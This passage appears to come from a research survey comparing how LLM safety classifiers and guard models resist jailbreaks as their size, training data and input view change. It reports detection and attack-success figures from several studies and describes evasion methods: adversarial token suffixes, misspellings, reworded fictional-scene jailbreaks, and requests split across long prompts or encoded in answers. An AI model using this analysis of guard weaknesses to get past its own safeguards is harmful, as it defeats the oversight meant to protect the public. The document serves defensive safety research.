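When the researchers trained classifiers on the strongest attack and tested them on a weaker one, the protection carried over at all sizes, and larger classifiers had no special advantage. When they trained on the weakest attack, which adds random text, and tested on the strongest, smaller classifiers improved more than larger ones. Attack success against the smaller ones fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that classifiers learn a simple rule from random text, such as treating odd strings as suspicious, and that this is enough to improve a classifier that fails almost every time, while one that already stops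 many attacks needs a more sophisticated rule to improve.

Size helped most when the attack was as strong as the training attacks but slightly different in form. The training attacks all added text at the end. When the team moved the added text slightly earlier, larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered, as the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier coped with the change on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder.

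When the team moved the added text to the beginning, no classifier reliably kept its protection at any size, although the team ran this test only once per classifier because of the resources it required. A larger classifier may be better at catching variants of known jailbreaks without being ready for a new kind. These attacks differed only in where they put a string of gibberish, while real jailbreaks, such as a fictional story and a coded message, differ much more.

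### When attacker and defender both spend more

Attackers can also spend more, so Howe and colleagues asked who gains when both sides do. For each classifier they measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of texts, and how this grew as the defender spent more on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the points lie roughly along a line, which corresponds to

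K = c · D^s,

where K is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, s is the slope of the line, and c depends on the classifier. If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending also doubles what the attacker needs. In these experiments s was below 1 for every size.

Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.6 and that an attacker needs 10 units to succeed 2% of the time against a defender who has spent 100 units on adversarial training. If the defender doubles its spending to 200, the attacker needs 10 × 2^0.6, or about 15, for the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles, to 20, therefore succeeds more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender is spending about 1,000 times as much as at the start, but the attacker needs only 64 times as much to maintain the 2% success rate. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the ones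 used in training.

A larger classifier changes c instead of s. If c triples in this example, the attacker needs about 45 units of compute instead of 15 when the defender uses 200. Howe and colleagues found that the lines for larger classifiers lay higher, so the attacker needed more compute against the same amount of defence. If this continued, a large enough classifier would take more compute to attack than to defend. The team presents this as a possibility, since at every size it tested the attacker still gained when both sides doubled their compute.

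The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much each uses in total. The defender's compute covers the whole training of a classifier that is then used on everyone's texts, while the attacker's covers a single text, and the attacker must start again with the next one. A universal jailbreak removes that disadvantage because the attacker can reuse it. Howe and colleagues made a separate attack for each text, so their results do not show whether universal jailbreaks become harder to find as classifiers grow.

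### Five sizes of Claude classifier

Sharma and colleagues tested how size affects safety classifiers trained to recognise chemical-weapons content. They trained input and output classifiers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of data for each. They compared the share of attacks that each classifier detected at a fixed false-positive rate.

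The test attacks were attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. Some used published jailbreaks, some came from the company's own testers, and some rewrote the questions through translation, ciphers or paraphrase. The team discarded any attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. It also set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques missing from the training data. Some of these were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers.

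Larger classifiers consistently detected more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap in detection rates between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack also shrank with size. Howe and colleagues similarly found that larger classifiers handled a slightly changed attack better, but the changes here included entirely new techniques.

Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. An unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar kind of answer, and the output classifier reads only the answer. The unfamiliar attacks were also more likely to degrade the guarded model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. The evidence that size helps against new attacks therefore comes from the input classifiers, because the set did not really test the output classifiers on unfamiliar material.

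Sharma and colleagues also tested how a classifier's size affects its false positives on harmless chemistry questions. One version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. When the team held the detection rate at 20%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both tests. The team concludes that smaller classifiers lack the chemistry knowledge to tell difficult science from dangerous science. An operator could use a larger classifier to block fewer chemists, or could lower its threshold to catch more attacks. But a useful safeguard has a detection rate far above 20%, and the benefit of size may differ at a stricter setting.

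Anthropic does not give the number of parameters in any of the five models, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much detection improves when a classifier doubles in size, or compare the improvement with its cost. The evidence also comes from one developer, one family of models and one type of harm. All five models used the same settings, which may have suited some better than others because the best learning rate usually depends on a model's size.

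The test also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Howe and colleagues aimed each attack at the classifier they were testing. A larger classifier might detect more of the attacks in a fixed set and still fail against a determined attacker almost as quickly as a smaller one.

### Why both results can hold

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's training data already contained attacks. Sharma and colleagues generated harmful and harmless texts and then altered them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. Their classifiers therefore resemble the ones that Howe and colleagues trained on attacks more than the ones whose robustness varied unpredictably with size. The match is not exact, because Howe and colleagues made new attacks against each classifier as it learned, while Sharma and colleagues prepared theirs in advance. Sharma and colleagues also left automated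 red-teaming data out of this system's training because the harmless examples it produced were too similar to the harmful ones.

Training every classifier on the same number of examples also favours larger ones if they need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. With the same training computation, smaller classifiers could be more robust. Canale estimates that a classifier ten times larger needs about 40% as many examples, but the same computation would train it on only 10% as many. A developer with few examples of real attacks has more reason to choose a large classifier than a developer who can easily generate more examples.

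Larger classifiers may also do better because they have more subject knowledge. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had been right before it, but the detection rate in the Anthropic experiment has no such condition. If a small classifier misses a question about nerve agents in a cipher, it may have failed to decode the cipher, or it may lack the chemistry knowledge to recognise the danger. More attack examples might teach it to recognise the cipher, but a lack of chemistry knowledge is a better reason to start from a larger model.

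To separate these explanations, a developer could train classifiers of several sizes, with and without attacks in the training data, and test each on the same harmful requests in plain and disguised form. If size helped as much on the plain requests as on the disguised ones, the gain would come from knowledge. If it helped mainly on the disguised requests, and only after training on attacks, the result would match Howe and colleagues' finding. Sharma and colleagues varied both classifier size and the number of attack techniques in the training data, but in separate experiments.

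### Related measurements from 2026

*ExpGuard* (2026) describes guard models with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, all based on Qwen2.5 and trained on the same data. The largest had the best average F1 score, 88.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The comparison isolates size, but it measures ordinary detection rather than resistance to attack. Results conflict for published guards, whose training may differ between sizes. In *TRACE* (2026), larger versions detected more harmful content, while in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), some smaller versions beat larger ones.

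Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give the most detailed measurements of the effect of size, but they varied the size of the model that a classifier reads, not the size of the classifier itself. They trained probes on the activations of 20 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their six tasks was to tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside jailbreaks. Each harmful request had a harmless twin in the same jailbreak wrapper, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the wrapper.

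Their measure of error is 1 − AUROC, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that guesses. With a million training examples, this error followed

E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in the model being read, in billions, and A and α are constants for each task and family. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, α was 0.22 for Qwen2.5 models, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. It fell from 0.18 with the smallest model to 0.056 with the largest. The same form of curve fitted the jailbreak task, with different constants.

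The benefit of doubling the number of parameters varied greatly between model families. On the true-or-false task, doubling cut the error by 24% for Qwen3.5 but only 7% for Ministral-3, so a model's size is not enough to predict how well a probe will work on it. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, compared with 240 on the largest.

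Since the probes stay tiny, these improvements come from what the language model has already learned. This supports the idea that a classifier built from a larger model detects more harmful requests partly because that model was already better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. But Wu and Wei did not test attackers who adapt to the probes, and AUROC does not measure how many more jailbreaks a larger model would help catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

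## Comparisons of published guard models of different sizes

Anyone can download and test a published guard model, unlike the five classifiers in Anthropic's size experiment, which only Anthropic can test. Several teams have run the same prompts through guards of many sizes, and two of them found smaller guards beating larger ones from the same family. These results may not contradict the claim that larger guards resist jailbreaks better, because each guard also had its own threshold and training. Correcting for the threshold alone reverses some of the rankings.

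### Two reversals in a test of ten guards

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts. The guards were supposed to block 935 of the prompts and allow the other 510. Young ranked them by the share of prompts they classified correctly. The smaller version ranked higher in both Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3 families. IBM's larger Granite Guardian ranked higher than its smaller one, but the two differed in release as well as size.

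| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts judged correctly | Harmless prompts judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 34.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 8.8% |
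| A filter that blocks everything | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |

The problem with ranking by accuracy is that it favors strict guards, because almost two thirds of the prompts were harmful. The last row, which is simple arithmetic, shows that a filter that blocked everything would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards.

Llama Guard 3 1B caught more harmful prompts than the 8B version, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. The bell-curve assumption used earlier for Companies A and B allows a rough correction. If the 1B version's threshold were strict enough to lower its false-positive rate to 2.7%, it would catch only about 8% of harmful prompts, compared with 21.8% for the 8B version, so the larger guard is clearly better after the correction. The same correction shrinks ShieldGemma 2B's lead over the 9B version but doesn't remove it. At a 4.1% false-positive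 rate, the 2B version would catch about 39% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the 9B version.

These estimates are approximate, partly because Young appears to have counted unreadable answers as errors. Two of the guards sometimes replied to a prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did this in 11.1% of cases.

Accuracy also depended on the template, the fixed set of instructions that surrounds the text a guard has to judge. Young tried seven templates on five of the guards. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across templates, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by one point. The 2B model's 20.7-point range is much larger than the 7.7-point gap between the two ShieldGemma models. Young did not try other templates on the 9B version.

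### The drop on novel prompts

For this test, Young took 1,300 prompts from public collections and wrote 145 novel ones, which put requests in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on novel ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, but accepts that the test cannot prove this.

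Part of the drop comes from the novel set's larger share of prompts labelled harmful, which was 93% (135 prompts) compared with 62% (800 prompts) in the public set. A guard that let everything through would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the novel set, a drop of almost 32 points without any overfitting. Counting only harmful prompts gives a fairer comparison. The results below, calculated from Young's totals, are given as ranges because they depend on how many of the ten harmless novel prompts each guard got right.

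| Guard | Public harmful prompts caught | Novel harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32–34% | 24–32% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but Llama Guard 3 8B's reported drop of 26.2 points almost disappears. Young suggests that smaller guards may generalise better because they memorise less. However, ShieldGemma's 2B version lost more on novel prompts than its 9B version. The 9B version was ahead by only three of the 145 novel prompts, and the margin of error for a set this small is 8.2 points either way.

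Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt that a guard was supposed to block comes from a customer who wants a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guard that allows this is arguably right, since it is meant to stop dangerous content, not enforce a shop's returns policy.

### Nineteen guards and the F1 score

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a much larger collection of examples. The team extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples. Each example that broke a rule had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The team concluded that size alone does not guarantee better moderation, because Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 score than the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423) and Granite Guardian 3B beat the 5B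 version (0.774 against 0.749).

F1 has the same weakness as accuracy in Young's test. When half the examples are harmful, a coin flip scores 0.5 and a filter that flags everything scores 0.67. Judging from its F1 and recall, only about half of Llama Guard 3 1B's alarms were correct in every field, no better than guessing. On social media, about 80% of the 8B version's alarms were correct. Its average was lower because it flagged very little in some other fields, catching only about 17% of violations in human resources. In law, its alarms were also no more reliable than chance. The test therefore compares a guard that did no better than guessing with one that was often too lenient, and neither would be much use in these fields.

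The Granite result also depends on the threshold. In law, one of the two fields where Kang and colleagues found the smaller version clearly superior, it caught 74% of violations and the larger version caught 51%. But their figures imply that the smaller version also flagged about 11% of harmless examples, compared with about 1% for the larger version. Under the bell-curve assumption, the smaller version would catch only about a third of violations if its threshold were set to match the larger version's false-positive rate.

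Kang and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their size comparison because both versions performed poorly. The 9B version still had a higher F1 than the 2B version in every field, which is the opposite of Young's result for the same two models.

The team also attacked the five best guards, using only examples that all five had caught beforehand. The attack success rate was 19.8% for WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, 92.8% for Granite Guardian 5B, and 64.5% for a guard that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge. None of the five was a larger or smaller version of another, so the test does not show whether size caused these large differences in resistance.

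### The same requests in disguise

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) comes closer to testing resistance to jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez ran 15 models on 100 very unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, both plain and disguised. They draw no conclusion about size, but their tables include four pairs of guards that differ in size.

The two versions in each pair were within two percentage points of each other on plain requests but differed more on disguised ones. When an attacker could choose the most effective kind of misspelling for each request, Llama Guard 3 1B missed 44% and the 8B version missed 20%. The Granite guards missed at most 5% of misspelled requests at any size, but some did so by flagging misspellings themselves. Granite Guardian 3 2B blocked 40% of safe requests with missing letters, while the 8B version blocked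 7%, an advantage for the larger model that miss rates alone don't show.

Bassani and Sanchez also tested whether guards recognised a known jailbreak or the harm inside it. The jailbreak sets a request inside a fictional scene. With the original jailbreak text, the Granite guards missed at most 2% of requests. The researchers then reworded the jailbreak but kept the same idea. The table gives the share of requests missed when the attacker could choose the best of five scenes.

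| Guard family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 (2B, 8B) | 98% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B, 8B) | 51% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | 100% | 68% |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | 87% | 80% |

The larger guard missed fewer harmful requests in three of the four pairs and tied with the smaller one in the fourth. This resembles Howe and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers kept more of their protection when an attack changed slightly. But Bassani and Sanchez did not report how often the guards blocked safe requests placed in the rewritten jailbreak, and the Granite guards had blocked many safe requests placed in the original version. Some of the larger guards' advantage could therefore come from stricter thresholds.

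The larger guards lost this advantage against an automated attack aimed at the guards themselves. When the attack added one token, the larger guard missed more requests than the smaller one in three of the four pairs, by 5 to 10 percentage points, though differences that small on 100 requests could be chance. When the attack added four tokens, every guard missed at least 81% of requests, so extra parameters in this range gave no useful protection.

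### General models as judges

If a guard's main limitation is its understanding of language, a capable general model should do better even without special training. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this by asking general models such as GPT-4 whether a prompt was harmful. They compared the answers with those of five specialised systems on 990 direct prompts and over 5,000 disguised ones. Their overall score is

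S = 0.25 · D₁ + 0.25 · D₂ + 0.5 · (1 − F),

where D₁ is the detection rate on direct harmful prompts, D₂ is the rate on jailbreaks and F is the false-positive rate on direct harmless prompts. A system that blocks nothing scores 0.5.

GPT-4 scored highest at 0.926. It detected about 87% of jailbreaks and about 87% of direct harmful requests, with 1.5% false positives. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and wrongly blocked 18.9% of harmless prompts. It used a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Another system, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost no direct harmful requests, so it seems to have learned to recognise the form of jailbreaks rather than harmful content.

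These results favour general capability, but they don't show that more parameters caused the improvement. General models also learn from far more text, and some of the specialised systems were built mainly to spot jailbreaks. In a post also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team says it could not plot performance against size because it did not know the size of most of the specialised systems. It adds that a general model's answers may reflect its developer's policies as well as its ability to recognise harm, and that it tested Llama Guard only on direct prompts.

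Newer guards have closed much of the gap. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Qwen3Guard 8B in its strict mode caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model about 15 times larger, caught 93.5% of the harmful requests, and Ministral 3B, also a general model, caught 92.9%. These three detection rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

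General models did better than specialised systems on jailbreaks, mainly because they blocked fewer harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Their median false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the specialised systems. But the specialised systems were five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and planted instructions, and Qwen3Guard was not among them, so the result is little evidence about guards that classify harm.

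Waibl and colleagues conclude that, within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly produce fewer false positives without catching more attacks. Ministral 14B caught 68.3% of jailbreaks with 9.7% false positives, while Ministral 3B caught 74.4% with 29.3%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 3B model would catch about 46% at the 14B model's false-positive rate. The larger model was therefore probably the better detector, even though it caught fewer jailbreaks at the tested setting.

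### What else differs between guards

Even at equal false-positive rates, most of these comparisons would not isolate size, because the guards also differ in training data and starting model. *TRACE* lists 10,500 training examples for each ShieldGemma model, 86,759 for WildGuard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. The two Llama Guard 3 models started from different language models, Llama 3.2 for the 1B version and Llama 3.1 for the 8B version. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard's average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605 between the first and fourth versions, while its size went from 7 to 12 billion parameters. Successive releases changed in several ways at once, so the improvement could have come from size, data or a better starting model.

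The source of the test prompts can favour particular models. Waibl and colleagues suspected this when Ministral 3B scored 97% on prompts that another model from the same company had helped to write. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, Ministral 3B's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

Results also depend on whether a guard was trained on material like that in the test. In *SafePro* (2026), Qwen3Guard 8B recognised only 10.9% of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, far below its score on ordinary harmful requests. In *BraveGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B were almost equally poor at judging records of what AI agents had done. Further training on such records improved both models far more than doubling the size had.

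Most of these studies measured false positives, but none compared the guards at the same false-positive rate. They used each guard's own "safe" or "unsafe" verdict at its default threshold. Kang and colleagues explain that many commercial guards don't provide the score behind the verdict, and that nobody has shown that the probabilities inside open guards are accurate estimates of harm. But even inaccurate probabilities are enough for comparing sizes if they rank harmful texts above harmless ones, because a researcher can then set every guard to the same false-positive rate. The ShieldGemma models would be a good place to start, since both come from the Gemma 2 family and were trained on the same number of examples.

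## What more and better training data adds

Published guards differ in both size and training data, so measuring the effect of data requires separate experiments. "More data" can mean more examples of the kinds already in the training set, examples of new kinds, or examples that the current classifier gets wrong. A million near-copies of one jailbreak would add almost no variety. Anthropic has tested how both the amount and the variety of training data affect its classifiers, and its later work suggests that extra examples eventually stop helping.

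### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues used language models to write training examples for their classifiers. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow or forbid. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Augmentation then turns each example into many by translating it, paraphrasing it, rewriting it in the style of a known jailbreak, or combining these changes. Each version keeps the original's meaning, so it also keeps the label. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

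The rules for harmless content cover ordinary chemistry, everyday requests, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money. A chemical-weapons classifier should let that last group through for other safeguards to handle. Some of the everyday topics reuse the vocabulary of the forbidden ones, so a classifier trained on both can't rely on the words alone. For example, the forbidden list includes scaling up production of a chemical agent and developing a release system for a weapon, while the harmless list includes scaling up agriculture and developing a release system for a computer program.

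Some of the team's classifiers also learned from attacks written by a language model. The model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlined a conversation and then filled in each stage. Successful attacks served as examples for later attempts. The team balanced these attacks with harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

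### Amount and variety

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using between a sixty-fourth and all of their training data. With more data, the classifiers detected substantially more attacks at a fixed limit on false positives. The team did not fit a formula to these results, so they give no general estimate of how much doubling the data would help.

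The team plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steps of equal length multiply the amount of data by the same factor, so even a steady rise means that each added example helps less. If the full set had 64,000 examples, going from 1,000 to 4,000 would take 3,000 new ones, but the same distance on the scale from 16,000 to 64,000 would take 48,000. The curve must also flatten eventually, because the detection rate cannot exceed 100%.

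In a separate experiment, the team kept the amount of training text at a quarter of the full set and varied the number of transformations, or ways of rewriting an example. The team trained input classifiers on one to 66 transformations and output classifiers on zero to 11. More transformations generally improved detection, and since the amount of text stayed the same, the improvement came from variety. Part of the improvement may reflect overlap with the test, because some test attacks used the same transformations as the training data.

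A developer can also put examples in a classifier's prompt without training it. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku. They chose examples that the model misclassified when its prompt had none, half harmful and half harmless. Adding examples generally improved detection but made every prompt longer. Even with 32 examples, the prompted Sonnet did not match the trained Haiku classifiers. Training made up for the difference in size, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of adjusting the model's parameters.

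In another comparison, a smaller model with better data and training did at least as well as a larger one while blocking far fewer harmless requests. The team's prototype classifiers, built on Sonnet, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team later built Haiku classifiers for the same kind of content, using an improved method that included more harmless rules, more training data and more transformations. On a sample of the attacks from the contest, these smaller classifiers were at least as robust as the originals, and their false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. Better data may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also changed the thresholds and training settings, and the contestants had aimed their attacks at the old system.

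### Why harmless examples help catch attacks

Harmless training examples had a surprisingly large effect on how well classifiers detected attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers with examples generated from the harmless rules and another without them. Both sets learned from the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. The generated examples improved robustness by over 40%.

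The likely reason is the limit on false positives. Suppose a classifier scores homework about acids at 0.7 and a disguised request for a weapon at 0.6. The operator can't block the attack without also blocking the homework. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework's score to 0.1, the operator can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the attack, even though the attack's score hasn't changed.

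The team also removed the groups of harmless rules one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining. Targeting a known weakness this way takes little work, because the developer only has to write a rule and generate the examples.

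### When extra examples make a classifier worse

Adding data can also lower performance. Many of the machine-generated attacks that Sharma and colleagues first counted as successful had produced an answer to a different question. Training on them lowered detection on the team's tests because the classifier learned to label harmless or irrelevant text as harmful. Classifiers trained on every attack that met the first definition of success also blocked too many harmless prompts.

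The team therefore compared the answer each attack produced with one from a model without safeguards, and kept the attack only if the two answers shared enough information. Automated attack data improved the prototype's classifiers, although the team later left it out of the chemical-weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to check the quality of attack data, but add that controlled experiments do not support all of their practical advice.

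A model's earlier training can also make it a worse classifier. The team trained three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as classifiers on identical data. The version that had only learned to predict text produced better classifiers than the versions trained to be only helpful or both helpful and harmless. The team suggests that an assistant may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the classifiers' rules forbid only chemical weapons.

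### Learning a new jailbreak from one example

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can learn from so few. They used six published kinds of jailbreak against three models, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts.

For each kind of jailbreak, a language model used a successful example to write 1,000 variants that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. The team fine-tuned the guard on these variants and ordinary user messages, then chose a threshold meant to keep the refusal rate unchanged. With one original example of each kind, this reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for altered versions of the jailbreaks, which were not in the training data.

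The variants were responsible for much of this improvement. The average attack success rate over both tests was 12% without any variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. The team repeated examples in the smaller training sets to match the size of the full one, so the ninefold difference came from variety rather than the number of training examples. The size of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest, in a range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, lowered attack success by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

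Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning takes many examples does not apply here, because Llama Guard 2 had already been trained on language and harmful requests. Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that searched for telltale character patterns. It too learned quickly from one example, but it lost much more of its protection when the attack changed.

The altered attacks all belonged to the same six families, so the result doesn't show that learning those six would protect against a seventh. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to the updated guard, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the updates work may design attacks around them. The low number of refusals may be partly due to training on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless test messages. The most important limit is that the developer can't respond to a jailbreak until somebody notices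 it. That delay may be acceptable when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, but not when a single answer could cause great harm.

### A probe that stopped improving

The strongest evidence that more data can stop helping comes from the linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues, the very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. The team trained it on about 25% of their labelled exchanges and found that adding more did not improve it. The probe also performed similarly with plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels and with graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.

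The probe may have lacked the capacity to learn more. It can only multiply activations by fixed weights and add up the results. In the team's illustration, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters would have only about 190,000 weights. If no weighted sum can separate some attacks from harmless exchanges, more examples of those attacks won't help. Alternatively, the additional data may have contained little new information, because the remaining examples came from the same rules and transformations as the first 25%.

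The Haiku classifiers of Sharma and colleagues benefited from larger training sets, which seems to support the capacity explanation. But the two teams used different training sets, and neither paper gives the total number of examples, so a quarter of the later set could be larger than the entire earlier one.

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, retraining more than one layer of a model on a fixed dataset helped little. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used the same roughly 70,000 prompts throughout, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and varied how much of a large Claude model they retrained as a classifier. Retraining only the last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much computation to run as the large model. Retraining the last 2, 4,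 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement.

The partly retrained classifiers matched some fully retrained models on the final test, which included attacks by human red-teamers, despite making larger errors than those models on held-back examples resembling the training data. How closely a classifier fit the generated examples was therefore a poor guide to how well it caught other attacks. The team attributes the partly retrained classifiers' better generalisation to the larger model they drew on.

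A developer could separate the explanations by training a probe on a model and fully retraining a copy of that model, using increasing fractions of the same data for both. The developer could then add new kinds of attack. The table gives hypothetical shares of attacks missed at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Training data | Probe, if capacity is the limit | Full model, if capacity is the limit | Probe, if data are the limit | Full model, if data are the limit |
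|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| One quarter | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| All, plus new kinds of attack | 10% | 3% | 6% | 4% |

If the probe's capacity is the limit, the full model keeps improving after the probe has stopped. If the data are the limit, both stop improving at about the same point, then improve again when new kinds of attack are added to the training data. The result could also fall in between, since a probe might have the capacity to learn some new attacks but not others.

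Both classifiers in this experiment should start from the same model, because models of different sizes may have learned from different amounts of text. This problem affects the size experiment by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who used the same five Claude models, report that the smaller ones had each learned from an amount of text proportional to their number of parameters. The smallest costs about 0.6% as much to run as the largest, so if cost roughly follows size, it had also learned from less than 1% as much text. Some of the advantage that Sharma and colleagues found for larger classifiers may therefore come from this earlier training data. Howe and colleagues' Pythia models had all learned from the same amount of text.

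For future classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding automated attacks, examples that better represent real traffic, and generated examples that target the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The probe's plateau suggests that new kinds of data like these may help more than extra examples of the old ones.

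## What the classifier is shown: prompts, responses or whole exchanges

However it is trained, a classifier can use only the information it receives. An input classifier receives only the prompt, an output classifier only the response, and an exchange classifier the response together with its prompt. This choice is a design decision, but its effect is hard to separate from that of classifier size because Anthropic changed both when it moved to an exchange classifier.

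### What each view leaves out

An input classifier judges an exchange before the guarded model answers. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven published models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. About half the prompts were labeled malicious, but a language-model judge found only 3.7% of the answers harmful. Of all the prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 got one from all seven. Even a classifier that judged every prompt correctly could not identify which of these exchanges to block. Part of the gap between malicious prompts and harmful answers comes from the labels, because two of the four prompt collections use "malicious" for attempts to plant instructions, which don't always ask for anything harmful.

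Harmless-looking prompts can also lead to harmful answers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examines a rule under which a developer reviews an answer only if the prompt showed some risk. The rule caught 77.3% of harmful answers and missed the 32 that followed prompts rated as having no risk. Only 12.8% of the answers it selected were harmful, so the developer would review about 850 answers to find about 109 harmful ones.

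Attackers can exploit this limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless prompt. No part looks dangerous by itself, and the request often becomes recognisable only when the guarded model starts to assemble the parts in its answer.

An output classifier has the opposite problem because it sees the response without the prompt. An instruction to heat the mixture for ten minutes and then add the second ingredient could come from a soup recipe or from something dangerous, and only the prompt shows which. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to answer in harmless-sounding terms whose real meaning depended on the prompt. Many other disguises, such as standard encodings, can be decoded without the prompt, so an output classifier can learn to catch them.

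Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this weakness in the output classifier, so they trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer. The later attacks got past both classifiers by disguising the request and, where necessary, the answer.

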